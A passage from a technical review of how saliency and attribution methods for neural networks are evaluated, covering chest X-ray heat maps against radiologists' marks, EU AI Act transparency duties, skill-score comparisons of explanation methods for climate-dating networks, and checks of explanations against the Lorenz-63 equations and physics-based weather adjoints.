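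The paper's scoring formula, which subtracts the variance between methods from the average overlap, doesn't settle the choice either. Elangovan and Ting report scores of 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3, apparently based on unweighted averages. With the weighted overlaps in the first table, InceptionV3 scores higher, at 0.706 compared with 0.694 for DenseNet201.

It is also doubtful that a map should stay the same between these two epochs. At epoch 8, all layers but the last still had the weights learned from photographs, so a large change may mean that the network has adapted to X-rays. InceptionV3 improved the most. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases found, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Adaptation can't fully explain the changes in the maps, however, because ResNet50V2 improved only moderately and had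 the lowest overlap.

Even a map that passes a well-designed stability test can be wrong. A method that marked the centre of every chest would score a perfect 1, and so would a faithful map of a network that always relied on the hospital's stamp. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they measured consistency rather than clinical correctness, and suggest adding radiologists' annotations.

### Heat maps against radiologists' marks

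The best-known comparison with such annotations is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022). It tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses the data to test multimodal language models, explains that two radiologists outlined the reference regions and three others marked the same images to set a human standard. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

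A year earlier, *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) had reported a more hopeful result, using eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps resembled a radiologist's gaze about as closely as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists look at much more than the lesion, so a map can resemble their gaze and still miss it.

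The newest test uses Saporta's annotations and X-rays from two more sources. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings in the Stanford images, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding hit the region 88.8% of the time. The maps' accuracy varied widely between conditions. For the convolutional network, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) in Hanoi.

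When a map misses the chest, the fault can lie with the map or the network. For the transformer, it probably lies with the Grad-CAM map, because Grad-CAM's concentration on the chest correlated poorly with that of LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. This is a reason not to rely on Grad-CAM's first place on ViT-Base in Kowsar and colleagues' main MedMNIST results.

### Can a map reveal a wrong prediction?

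Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether a map could warn of an error. They counted a prediction as a flag when the network reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false, depending on the network and site, so there was plenty to detect. For each flag they calculated how strongly the attribution concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

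An even spread over the whole image gives $E = 1$. The score for how well $E$ separates correct flags from false ones is the probability that a random correct flag has a higher $E$ than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network, $E$ scored 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured as the distance from its decision threshold, scored higher at each site, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685 respectively.

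Combining the two did not help. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false than other flags with the same confidence, so a detector fitted there gave $E$ a small negative weight. In Hanoi the relation was positive, and the detector did worse than one that used no maps. Much of the reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at each site, since $E$ was close to chance within single findings at both. But a hospital that installs such a detector won't know its own mix in advance.

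Chapagai and colleagues also point out an exact relation between map and prediction in networks like DenseNet-121. The last layer averages each grid $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, multiplies the averages by the weights $w_{kc}$ for class $c$, and adds a constant $b_c$. The class score $f_c$ therefore satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_{kc} A^k_{ij}\Big) = Z\,(f_c - b_c).$$

The inner sum is the Grad-CAM map, up to a constant factor, before the method drops negative values. The total heat therefore repeats the class score, and only the location of the heat can add information. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest, as a real finding does.

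This is the best available evidence that plausible maps accompany wrong predictions, but $E$ is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment. It measures whether the heat is in the chest, not whether it is on a lesion. A radiologist might see healthy lung at the hot spot and reject the flag, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with readers. Some of the "false" flags in the NIH data may also be real findings, because the software that extracted the labels from written reports missed some.

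Small studies with clinicians suggest that heat maps can mislead them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students X-rays with AI diagnoses, half of them wrong. On a five-point scale, the participants rated heat maps at 2.73 for understandability, below no explanation (3.24) and a box around the finding (3.67). They also thought heat maps slowed them down. Half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other format. But each format had only one correct and one incorrect case, so a single hard case could explain a format's bad result.

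*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) includes an example of the opposite error in its reader study with eight clinicians. The model correctly classified one lesion as malignant, but seven clinicians thought its heat map focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The map may well have been the reason they missed the cancer despite the correct prediction. The paper presents this as one of a few controversial cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

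### One scan or a new sign of disease

When a clinician checks one scan, the signs of the disease are already known, so radiologists' marks are a sensible standard for judging a heat map. Heat in an unexpected place is a reason to look again. The evidence favours using the network's confidence, rather than its heat maps, to decide which flags to distrust. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the convolutional network's flags with the highest confidence reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ reduced it to 50.3%.

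A researcher looking for a new sign of disease can pool the maps of thousands of patients with known diagnoses, so that random errors in single maps largely cancel. Pooled maps did carry information in the study by Chapagai and colleagues. For five of the six findings with enough flags to compare, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH, although $E$ could not identify the false flags at either site. Averages can also mislead, since this shift disappeared when all findings were combined.

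Pooling doesn't remove errors that all the maps share. When patients are too ill to stand, hospitals often X-ray them from front to back. If a network learns to recognise that view and associates it with disease, the average map may highlight its traces in thousands of patients, and a researcher could mistake them for a sign of the disease. Radiologists' marks can't distinguish these traces from an undiscovered sign, because radiologists don't mark signs they don't know about. A benchmark like Saporta's would count even a real undiscovered sign as a miss.

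The researcher therefore needs other checks, such as whether separately trained networks highlight the same region, whether the pattern holds at other hospitals and within a single X-ray view, and whether the proposed sign, measured directly, predicts disease in new patients. Agreement between epochs 8 and 19 of one network is very weak evidence that the sign is real, because both versions learned from the same images and may share the same shortcut.

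### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems without naming any attribution method. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A heat map could help meet these duties, but given the results from Hanoi, a manufacturer would do well to supply tested confidence scores too.

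Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. It does not cover a diagnostic device that counts as high-risk solely because it is a regulated medical product under Annex I.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry failed to win a separate route for medical devices, and the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the high-risk rules still cover them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated in October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products, including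 medical devices. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the high-risk requirements, and it covers quality management.

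## Choosing a method for networks that date climate maps

Climate scientists also search pooled attributions for unknown patterns, and they too lack labeled regions to check the attributions against. Labe and Barnes (2021), in *Detecting Climate Signals Using Explainable AI With Single-Forcing Large Ensembles*, trained a network to identify the decade of a global temperature map, then used explanations of its predictions to find the regions where human influence on the climate is clearest.

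### The dating task

The maps show yearly average temperatures near the surface from 1920 to 2080, simulated by the climate model CESM1. The network is small and fully connected, meaning each neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below. It gives each decade a probability, and the predicted date is the average of the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for the 2000s and 0.3 for the 2010s give $0.7 \cdot 2005 + 0.3 \cdot 2015 = 2008$.

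To date a climate map correctly, the network has to find temperature patterns that change over the decades and stand out from natural variability. These patterns are the useful result, since the simulation already supplies the date. Labe and Barnes used relevance propagation to locate them, and the most relevant regions were the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia.

They also varied the simulated climate. One set included all influences, another held industrial aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the surface) at 1920 levels, and a third did the same with greenhouse gases. Southeast Asia was less relevant when aerosols stayed at 1920 levels, which suggests that the other networks had learned the local effect of aerosols. The regional results varied little across 100 networks per set, each trained on a different selection of runs. To remove noise, Labe and Barnes trained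 500 more networks on data with shuffled years and masked any relevance below the 95th percentile of those networks' values.

All of this relied on one attribution method, an alpha-beta rule that keeps only positive contributions, so its maps cannot show that a region counted against the predicted decade.

### Opposite signs in the North Atlantic

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, repeated the dating task to compare methods. For a map of the year 2068, they applied DeepSHAP and LRP-z, a version of relevance propagation that they describe as equivalent to input times gradient. The two attributions shared features in Australia and around Antarctica but had opposite signs in parts of the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools while most of the world warms. Depending on the method, a researcher could conclude that the cold patch helped the network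 recognise the 2060s or counted against that decade.

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values without running the network on many subsets of features. It builds on DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which runs the network on the input and on a baseline and passes the differences back layer by layer. In their saturated network, $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, going from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's output changes half as much as its input, so the multiplier is ½. Each feature changes the ReLU's input by −1, which becomes −½ after the ReLU and +½ after the minus sign in front of it. The scores are therefore (½, ½), whereas the gradient gave zero. In a deep network, DeepSHAP combines such multipliers across the layers, but the result only approximates the Shapley values.

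Bommer and colleagues standardised the temperatures in each grid cell, so an all-zero map represents the average climate of the training data. DeepSHAP used this map as its baseline and input times gradient uses it implicitly, so the opposite signs must come from how the two methods handle the network's nonlinearity. A different baseline could change the signs again. *Carefully Choose the Baseline* warns that attributions in geoscience depend greatly on this choice. With a 1920s map as the baseline, for example, the scores would explain what distinguishes 2068 from the 1920s rather than from the average climate.

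### Five properties and a skill score

The data came from 40 simulation runs (ensemble members) that differ only in the initial state of the atmosphere. Each run covers 161 years, with one map per year, for a total of 6,440 maps. Bommer and colleagues reserved eight runs for testing. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which had average test accuracies of 67% and 71%, respectively.

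They had no reference explanations, so they scored the methods on five properties, with two metrics for each. They used Quantus, a software library that implements many such metrics.

| Property | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Average Sensitivity, Local Lipschitz Estimate | how much the attribution changes after small changes to the map |
| Faithfulness | ROAD, Faithfulness Correlation | whether replacing high-scoring cells changes the predicted decade, and whether the scores of masked cells match the change in output |
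| Complexity | Complexity (entropy), Sparseness (Gini index) | how concentrated the scores are |
| Localisation | Top-K, Relevance Rank Accuracy | how many of the highest scores fall in a chosen box, here the North Atlantic |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomization Test, Random Logit | how much the attribution changes with noise in the weights, or when the user asks about another decade |

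The best possible score is 0 on some metrics and 1 on others. To put them on one scale, Bommer and colleagues borrowed the skill score from weather forecasting, which measures how far a forecast improves on a reference forecast. Here the reference is a map of random numbers between 0 and 1. If a method scores $q_m$ and the random map scores $q_r$, the skill is

$$S = 1 - \frac{q_m}{q_r} \ \text{ if the best score is 0,} \qquad S = \frac{q_m - q_r}{1 - q_r} \ \text{ if the best score is 1.}$$

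A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse. Suppose a method scores 0.16 on ROAD and the random map scores 0.40. Lower is better, so the method's skill is $1 - 0.16/0.40 = 0.6$. On Sparseness, where higher is better, a map of uniform random numbers scores about ⅓, so a method that scores 0.6 has a skill of $(0.6 - ⅓)/(1 - ⅓) = 0.4$.

The common scale makes the scores easier to read, but equal skills on different metrics are not equally good. The reference for robustness is a random map that changes completely each time, so it is easy to beat. On the fully connected network, all methods had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93, but the lowest skill leaves 15% of the random map's instability, about twice the 7% left by the highest.

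Entropy has the opposite problem, in that it gives low skills even to maps that concentrate their scores in a small share of the cells. This happens because entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. On the 13,680-cell grid that Bommer and colleagues used, a map that spread its scores evenly over a tenth of the cells and put zero everywhere else would have a skill of only about 0.23. The low skills they attribute to noisy climate data may therefore come partly from the metric itself.

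### Results on the two networks

Some of the methods measure slopes, meaning how much the network's output changes with a small change in each input. These are gradient maps, SmoothGrad, and its relatives NoiseGrad (which averages over noisy weights) and FusionGrad (which averages over noisy weights and inputs). Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepSHAP instead measure how much each input contributes to the output.

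| Property | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | all methods similar | lower overall and more varied; a composite of several propagation rules is best |
| Faithfulness | contribution methods best, with skills up to 0.6 | contribution methods still best, except DeepSHAP and the composite rule |
| Complexity | contribution methods more concentrated | the same, except the alpha-beta rule and DeepSHAP |
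| Localisation | low for all; the alpha-beta rule is best | low for all; FusionGrad is best and the alpha-beta rule second worst |
| Randomisation | slope methods best | slope methods best |

Bommer and colleagues conclude that results for faithfulness and randomisation carry over between architectures, while results for robustness, complexity and localisation depend on the network. This is true of the two groups of methods but not of every method, since DeepSHAP was less faithful on the convolutional network.

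The results that carried over depend heavily on how the metrics score explanations. For example, if $f = 2x$ and a colder-than-average cell has $x = -1$, resetting $x$ to 0 raises the output by 2. The cell's contribution was therefore −2, but the gradient is +2. This is why slope methods do badly on Faithfulness Correlation even when they compute every slope correctly. The results also depend on which values replace the masked cells. Bommer and colleagues recommend random values between 0 and 1 because they resemble noise, but in standardised data every such value is warmer than average. If a network dates maps by their warming, masking early maps this way adds some of the signal that masking is supposed to remove.

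The randomisation test, however, favours noisy methods, as Binder and colleagues had found on photographs. The skill score does not correct this, because its reference for this property is a map that never changes. That map's correlation with itself is 1, so the skill is 1 minus the method's correlation.

The size of the North Atlantic box limits the localisation skill a map can reach under Top-K, which takes the highest-scoring tenth of all cells, about 1,370, and calculates what share of them lies in the box. The box contains only about 600 cells, so even a map that ranked all of them in the top tenth would have a skill of only 0.4 or slightly more. Bommer and colleagues reported skills of at most 0.33, which they consider low, and suspect that they chose the wrong box. The limit explains only part of the low skill, because Relevance Rank Accuracy has no such limit and its skills were low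 too. The box may also be too large. It runs from 20° to 60° north and from 10° to 80° west, which includes much of eastern North America, whereas Labe and Barnes used a box about a tenth as large, in degrees, for the cold patch itself.

### Why two methods did worse on the convolutional network

The convolutional network applies filters of 6 × 6 cells, so it learns patterns across neighbouring cells, while relevance in the fully connected network can change from one cell to the next. Bommer and colleagues suggest that the alpha-beta rule works less well for patterns across cells because it drops all negative contributions. A filter that detects a cold patch next to warm water, for instance, would need both positive and negative weights. Without the negative contributions, the attribution can lose the contrast that the filter responds to and highlight less distinct features.

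For DeepSHAP, they blame correlation between features. Neighbouring cells warm and cool together, and a filter combines them, so it is hard to separate their contributions. They suggest a variant, PartitionSHAP, which should handle correlated features better. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them. The convolutional network also has a pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small block and could cause problems too. Training networks with different filter sizes, with and without pooling, would help distinguish these causes.

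### Three steps to a choice

Bommer and colleagues propose that researchers choose a method in three steps:

1. Decide which properties the task requires.
2. Calculate skill scores for several methods on those properties.
3. Choose the best method by its skill scores or its ranks.

In one study of networks that date climate maps, researchers required an explanation method to be robust and faithful, give concentrated scores, and respond to changes in the network's weights. They chose LRP-z for the fully connected network and noted that input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were also suitable.

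LRP-z is weak on randomisation, one of the four properties they required, so they suggest adding a slope method such as SmoothGrad. The procedure has no rule for trading one property against another, so the researcher sets the weights, even if only by looking at a chart. Suppose one method has a skill of 0.60 on both faithfulness and randomisation, and another has 0.30 on faithfulness and 0.95 on randomisation. With equal weights, the second method wins by 0.625 to 0.60. If faithfulness counts double, the first wins by 0.60 to 0.52. Using ranks instead of skills in the third step also changes the weights, because a tiny lead then counts as much as a large one.

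A method's rank can also depend on which metric is used to measure a property. Bommer and colleagues measured faithfulness with Faithfulness Correlation and ROAD. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, input times gradient ranks third of 17 methods on images by Faithfulness Correlation but fifteenth by ROAD. *NObSP* (2026), which uses Faithfulness Correlation and Sparseness, concludes that no single metric is neutral across families of attribution methods.

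The procedure is still better than choosing a method because it is popular, since it makes researchers state what they need and shows which methods serve those needs poorly. Researchers should fix the properties, metrics and weights before looking at any attributions, so that their preference for a particular map doesn't influence those choices. Faithfulness should count most for this task, because the conclusion is about which regions the network used. A concentrated map is easier to read, but a climate signal may be spread over half an ocean.

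### From the network to the climate

From the LRP-z map for 2068, Bommer and colleagues concluded that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cold patch. A high skill score supports this conclusion about the network, but none of the five properties measures whether the region matters in the climate.

The Arctic warms faster than the rest of the world, but Labe and Barnes found that it was not relevant for dating the maps, probably because its temperatures vary so much from year to year. Relevance in this task therefore reflects how reliably a region's temperature indicates the date, not how important the region is to the climate.

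The simulation may also be wrong. Labe and Barnes tested their networks on a reconstruction of observed temperatures. The network trained on simulations with all influences, the most realistic set, ordered the years roughly correctly only after 1980. The one trained on simulations with aerosols fixed at 1920 levels did better over the whole period, although its dates were about four decades off. Even a perfect explanation of either network would reveal patterns in CESM1, only some of which exist in the real climate. Comparing the simulations gives stronger evidence about aerosols than any skill score, because it shows the effect of changing a cause, but only within CESM1.

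Retraining a network without a region can test whether the prediction needs that region. Uebbing, Joakimsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Feature Reduction*, did something similar with IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice. They used attributions to choose which input variables to drop, then retrained the network on the rest. Forecasts were generally better with fewer inputs, but the additional inputs helped in unusual events. Inputs that seem unimportant on average may therefore matter in the cases scientists care about most.

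### Later use and criticism

Later work has often cited Bommer and colleagues without following their procedure. Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, studied a convolutional network that predicts the next day's movement of Arctic sea ice. They left out DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, saying that Shapley methods have difficulty with continuous data and that both methods are noisy. They checked relevance propagation against linear regression, perturbation tests and the known physics of sea ice instead of scoring its properties. The methods generally showed that wind matters most, as expected, but were less consistent about where it matters.

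That agreement is reassuring, but it was a fairly easy test. Linear regression predicted the ice almost as well as the network, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.81, so the main relationship was already known and nearly linear. The agreement gives less support to the more surprising result, that wind over land is highly relevant to ice offshore. Winds over land and sea are correlated, so the network may use wind over land as a stand-in for wind over sea. This would still be useful for forecasting, but it would not show that wind over land moves the ice.

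*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied many of the same metrics to classifiers of satellite images. On Average Sensitivity, Grad-CAM was the most robust method on two datasets and occlusion on the third, but on the Local Lipschitz Estimate, DeepLIFT was the most robust on all three. Bommer and colleagues used only the Local Lipschitz Estimate to compare the robustness of methods across their two networks, so their finding that robustness depends on the architecture might change with Average Sensitivity.

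*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) replaces the framework with its own. Its attribution score measures whether an explanation predicts the direction and size of the change in a forecast, which could help decide between maps with opposite signs. It also measures robustness differently from Bommer and colleagues, who added noise that varies independently from cell to cell. Real temperature anomalies cover whole regions, so such noise produces unrealistic, off-manifold inputs. An explanation's stability under this noise may be a poor guide to its stability between two plausible climates.

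O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that attributions alone can make a climate model trustworthy. Attributions relate inputs to outputs, whereas climate modellers trust their physical models partly because they can trace an error to a component, such as the treatment of clouds. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues recommend networks whose parts have known roles, such as layers that enforce conservation of energy. This would help most with finding faults in a model. A scientist trying to find where warming first becomes detectable would still need a way to compare regions, and could not take good forecasts as proof that the explanation is physically right. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found that in a small system with known equations, explanations can depart furthest from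 the physics where the network forecasts best.

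## Checking explanations of a forecast against known equations

When the equations are known, a researcher can calculate the derivatives that a perfect forecasting model would have and compare a network's explanations with them. Higgs and colleagues could measure how far explanations differ from the physics because they chose a system with only three equations. Bommer and colleagues could only score properties such as robustness, because nobody knows the right attribution for a network that dates climate maps.

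### The Lorenz-63 system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the system in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Its state consists of three numbers that change over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z,$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. Plotted in three dimensions, the path of the state looks like a butterfly. It circles in one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crosses the centre to the other. Inside a lobe, two nearby starting states stay close together over a short forecast. Near the centre, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can decide which lobe the system enters next.

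Higgs and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, which takes the numerical solver 25 steps. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data ($R^2 = 0.9999$).

### Three reference explanations

The equations determine how a small difference $\delta$ between two starting states evolves:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = J\,\delta, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -\sigma & \sigma & 0 \\ \rho - z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -\beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

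Solving this along the path for 0.25 time units gives a matrix $M$ that turns the starting difference into the final one. Its entry $M_{ji}$ is the derivative of forecast variable $j$ with respect to starting variable $i$. Meteorologists call $M$ the tangent-linear model and its transpose the adjoint.

Higgs and colleagues then took the formulas of existing explanation methods and put $M$ in place of the network's gradient. This gave three reference explanations that do not involve the network at all. For a starting state $s$ and a baseline $s'$, they are:

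| Reference | Formula | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | $M_{ji}(s)$ | gradient map |
| Derivative weighted by the state | $s_i\,M_{ji}(s)$ | input times gradient; relevance propagation with the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules |
| Derivative integrated from a baseline | $(s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 M_{ji}\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)\,d\alpha$ | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values |

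At 500 states, the explanations from the seven methods fell into these three groups. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matched reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one, except for the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Signs were a weaker test. They agreed with the matched reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with a mismatched one in 65% to 76%, where guessing would give about 50%.

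Each group of methods did best against its own reference. If there were one true explanation that some methods approximated better than others, the same methods should have done best against every reference. Take $f(s) = s^2$ at $s = -3$ with baseline 0. The derivative is −6, because raising $s$ slightly lowers the output. The derivative times the state is 18. The integral of the derivative from the baseline to $s$ is 9, which is the actual change in output. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different quantities, so comparing a gradient map with the integral doesn't test whether the gradient is right.

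The distinction between the second and third groups is less clear. Input times gradient is a first-order approximation of the difference between the forecast and the forecast for an all-zero input, so someone who wants that difference can fairly call 18 a bad estimate of it. The state-weighted reference is the same approximation with the true derivatives. A good match with it therefore shows that the network's derivatives are close to the true ones, but not that the method divides up a forecast well.

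The choice of baseline mattered here too. With the average state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the two lobes roughly equal importance. When Higgs and colleagues moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, importance nearly vanished for states close to it and grew towards the right lobe. Shapley values that filled in missing features from nearby states looked much like a gradient map. The average state is an odd baseline for this system. Its $x$ and $y$ are near 0, and if both are exactly 0, the equations keep them there while $z$ decays to 0, so the system never passes through that state as it moves around the two lobes.

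### A synthetic climate with known contributions

An older benchmark has a single right answer by design. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between points as in real observations. They then calculated a response for each map by adding up one function per point:

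$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ consists of six straight pieces with different slopes. Since the points do not interact, the contribution of point $i$ relative to a zero baseline is $C_i(x_i)$.

A fully connected network learned the response with an $R^2$ slightly above 99%. On average, gradient maps and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation with the true contributions, while input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the z-rule of relevance propagation all had correlations of about 0.8. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad measure slopes, and Mamalakis and colleagues have no reference slopes to compare them with. The Lorenz study adds reference slopes and variables that interact.

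For a sum of separate functions, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give exactly $C_i(x_i)$, so they would have scored 1 instead of 0.8 if the network had learned $F$ perfectly. Nearly all of the shortfall must therefore come from errors in what the network learned. Neighbouring temperatures rise and fall together, so the network can probably rely on the wrong neighbour without losing much accuracy. Explanations were worse for a linear regression, a less accurate model with an $R^2$ of 65%, where input times gradient averaged only about 0.55.

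The benchmark also showed a problem with the alpha-beta rule, which Labe and Barnes had used to find climate signals. In one example, the rule gave the whole Atlantic positive scores although its true contribution was negative. Suppose a feature activates one neuron that raises the output a little and another that lowers it a lot. The rule passes relevance back only through the first neuron, so the feature gets a positive score. A region highlighted on such a map may therefore have lowered the output.

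### Good forecasts with wrong derivatives

The main finding of Higgs and colleagues is that the network's explanations agreed least with the physics in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. For each state, they calculated the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which $M$ stretches a small difference. This ratio is high in the unstable corridor between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the explanations' error against the matched reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error rose with the ratio, but only weakly (correlation 0.23).

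A network can forecast well and still have the wrong derivatives, because training penalises only forecast errors. An $R^2$ of 0.9999 corresponds to a typical error of about 1% of a variable's standard deviation. If a network adds a ripple of $0.01\sin(100x)$ to the right answer, in units of that standard deviation, no forecast changes by more than 0.01, but the slope changes by up to 1. Neighbouring states in the corridor have very different futures, so the network has to learn the steep slopes between them to forecast at all. In the lobes, where neighbouring states have similar futures, many wrong slopes would fit almost as well as the right ones.

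The shape of the data makes this worse. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) points out that the set of states a chaotic system visits is very thin in the directions in which differences between nearby states shrink. The training data hardly vary in those directions, so they provide little information about the derivative there. In that paper's tests on noisy Lorenz-63 data, models trained in the ordinary way had particular trouble reproducing the rate at which these differences shrink.

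A simpler explanation could be that the corridor had more training examples, so the network learned everything better there, including the derivatives. Higgs and colleagues reject this because the forecasts were worse in the corridor. That rules out a general improvement from extra data, but the corridor is also harder to forecast, so extra data could still have improved the derivatives while forecast errors stayed high. Training a second network on equal numbers of examples from each region would settle the question.

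Part of the pattern may also come from the error measure, which was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the explanation and the reference. If the true derivatives are (4, 0) and the network has (4, 0.5), the error is 0.008. If they are (0.5, 0) and the network has (0.5, 0.5), the error is 0.29, although the network is off by the same amount. Small differences grow little in the lobes, so the derivatives there are smaller and the same mistake produces a larger error. This makes it less surprising that agreement was worst in the lobes, but a scientist who read the second explanation would still wrongly conclude that both variables matter equally, when only one matters.

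### Robustness in a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues object to Bommer and colleagues' treatment of robustness as a virtue, because an unstable explanation may be physically right near a tipping point. For example, the Lorenz equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so the effect of $x$ on the later value of $z$ has opposite signs at two mirrored states. Near the centre those two states are close together, so a correct explanation has to change quickly between them. A method that gave both states the same scores would be more robust but incorrect. Where a reference exists, it makes more sense to check whether the explanation changes as much as the reference does.

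They similarly object to faithfulness tests that change one feature at a time, because this creates off-manifold inputs. They suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together, such as those that make up a weather front.

AI weather models may not be sensitive enough to very small changes in the starting state. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that the smallest errors in physics-based models grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. None of the AI models tested reproduces this growth, although their forecasts are accurate and larger errors grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds the same weakness in four recent AI models, although errors in them do spread correctly to larger scales. Gradients describe a model's response to very small changes, which is the response these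 AI models get wrong. An explanation that hardly changes from one starting state to the next could therefore mean that the model lacks part of the dynamics.

### Physics references for AI weather models

An AI weather model typically predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead and feeds its output back in for longer forecasts. Its gradient with respect to the starting state is the same kind of quantity as the adjoint of a physics-based model, so the comparison made for Lorenz-63 is possible in principle. However, the physics-based model only approximates the atmosphere.

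Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared an AI weather model with a physics adjoint for the 2010 cyclone Xynthia. They computed which starting conditions most affected the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. The AI model and the adjoint were both sensitive to a narrow filament of moisture west of the Azores. But the AI model also responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, for no physical reason known to the researchers, and relied heavily on geopotential (roughly, the height of pressure surfaces). The comparison covers only one storm, and it is only visual because the two models differ in their variables, resolution and starting data.

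Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got a much less favourable result for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. When they disturbed the wind at one point in the jet stream, GraphCast still showed a strong response at that point six hours later, while in the physics-based model the disturbance had moved downstream. GraphCast's temperature sensitivity lacked the expected upstream pattern, and its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times as strong as in the physics adjoint. They had checked that the derivatives were numerically correct, so the odd patterns come from GraphCast, not from the explanation method. The moisture result is harder to judge because their physics adjoint omits processes such as convection that GraphCast's gradient includes.

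A more recent study, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026), reports more encouraging results, with correlations above 0.7 between AI and physics sensitivities in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. The difference from the GraphCast result may come from the longer forecast or a different physics adjoint. Neither comparison can separate the network's mistakes from differences between the two systems.

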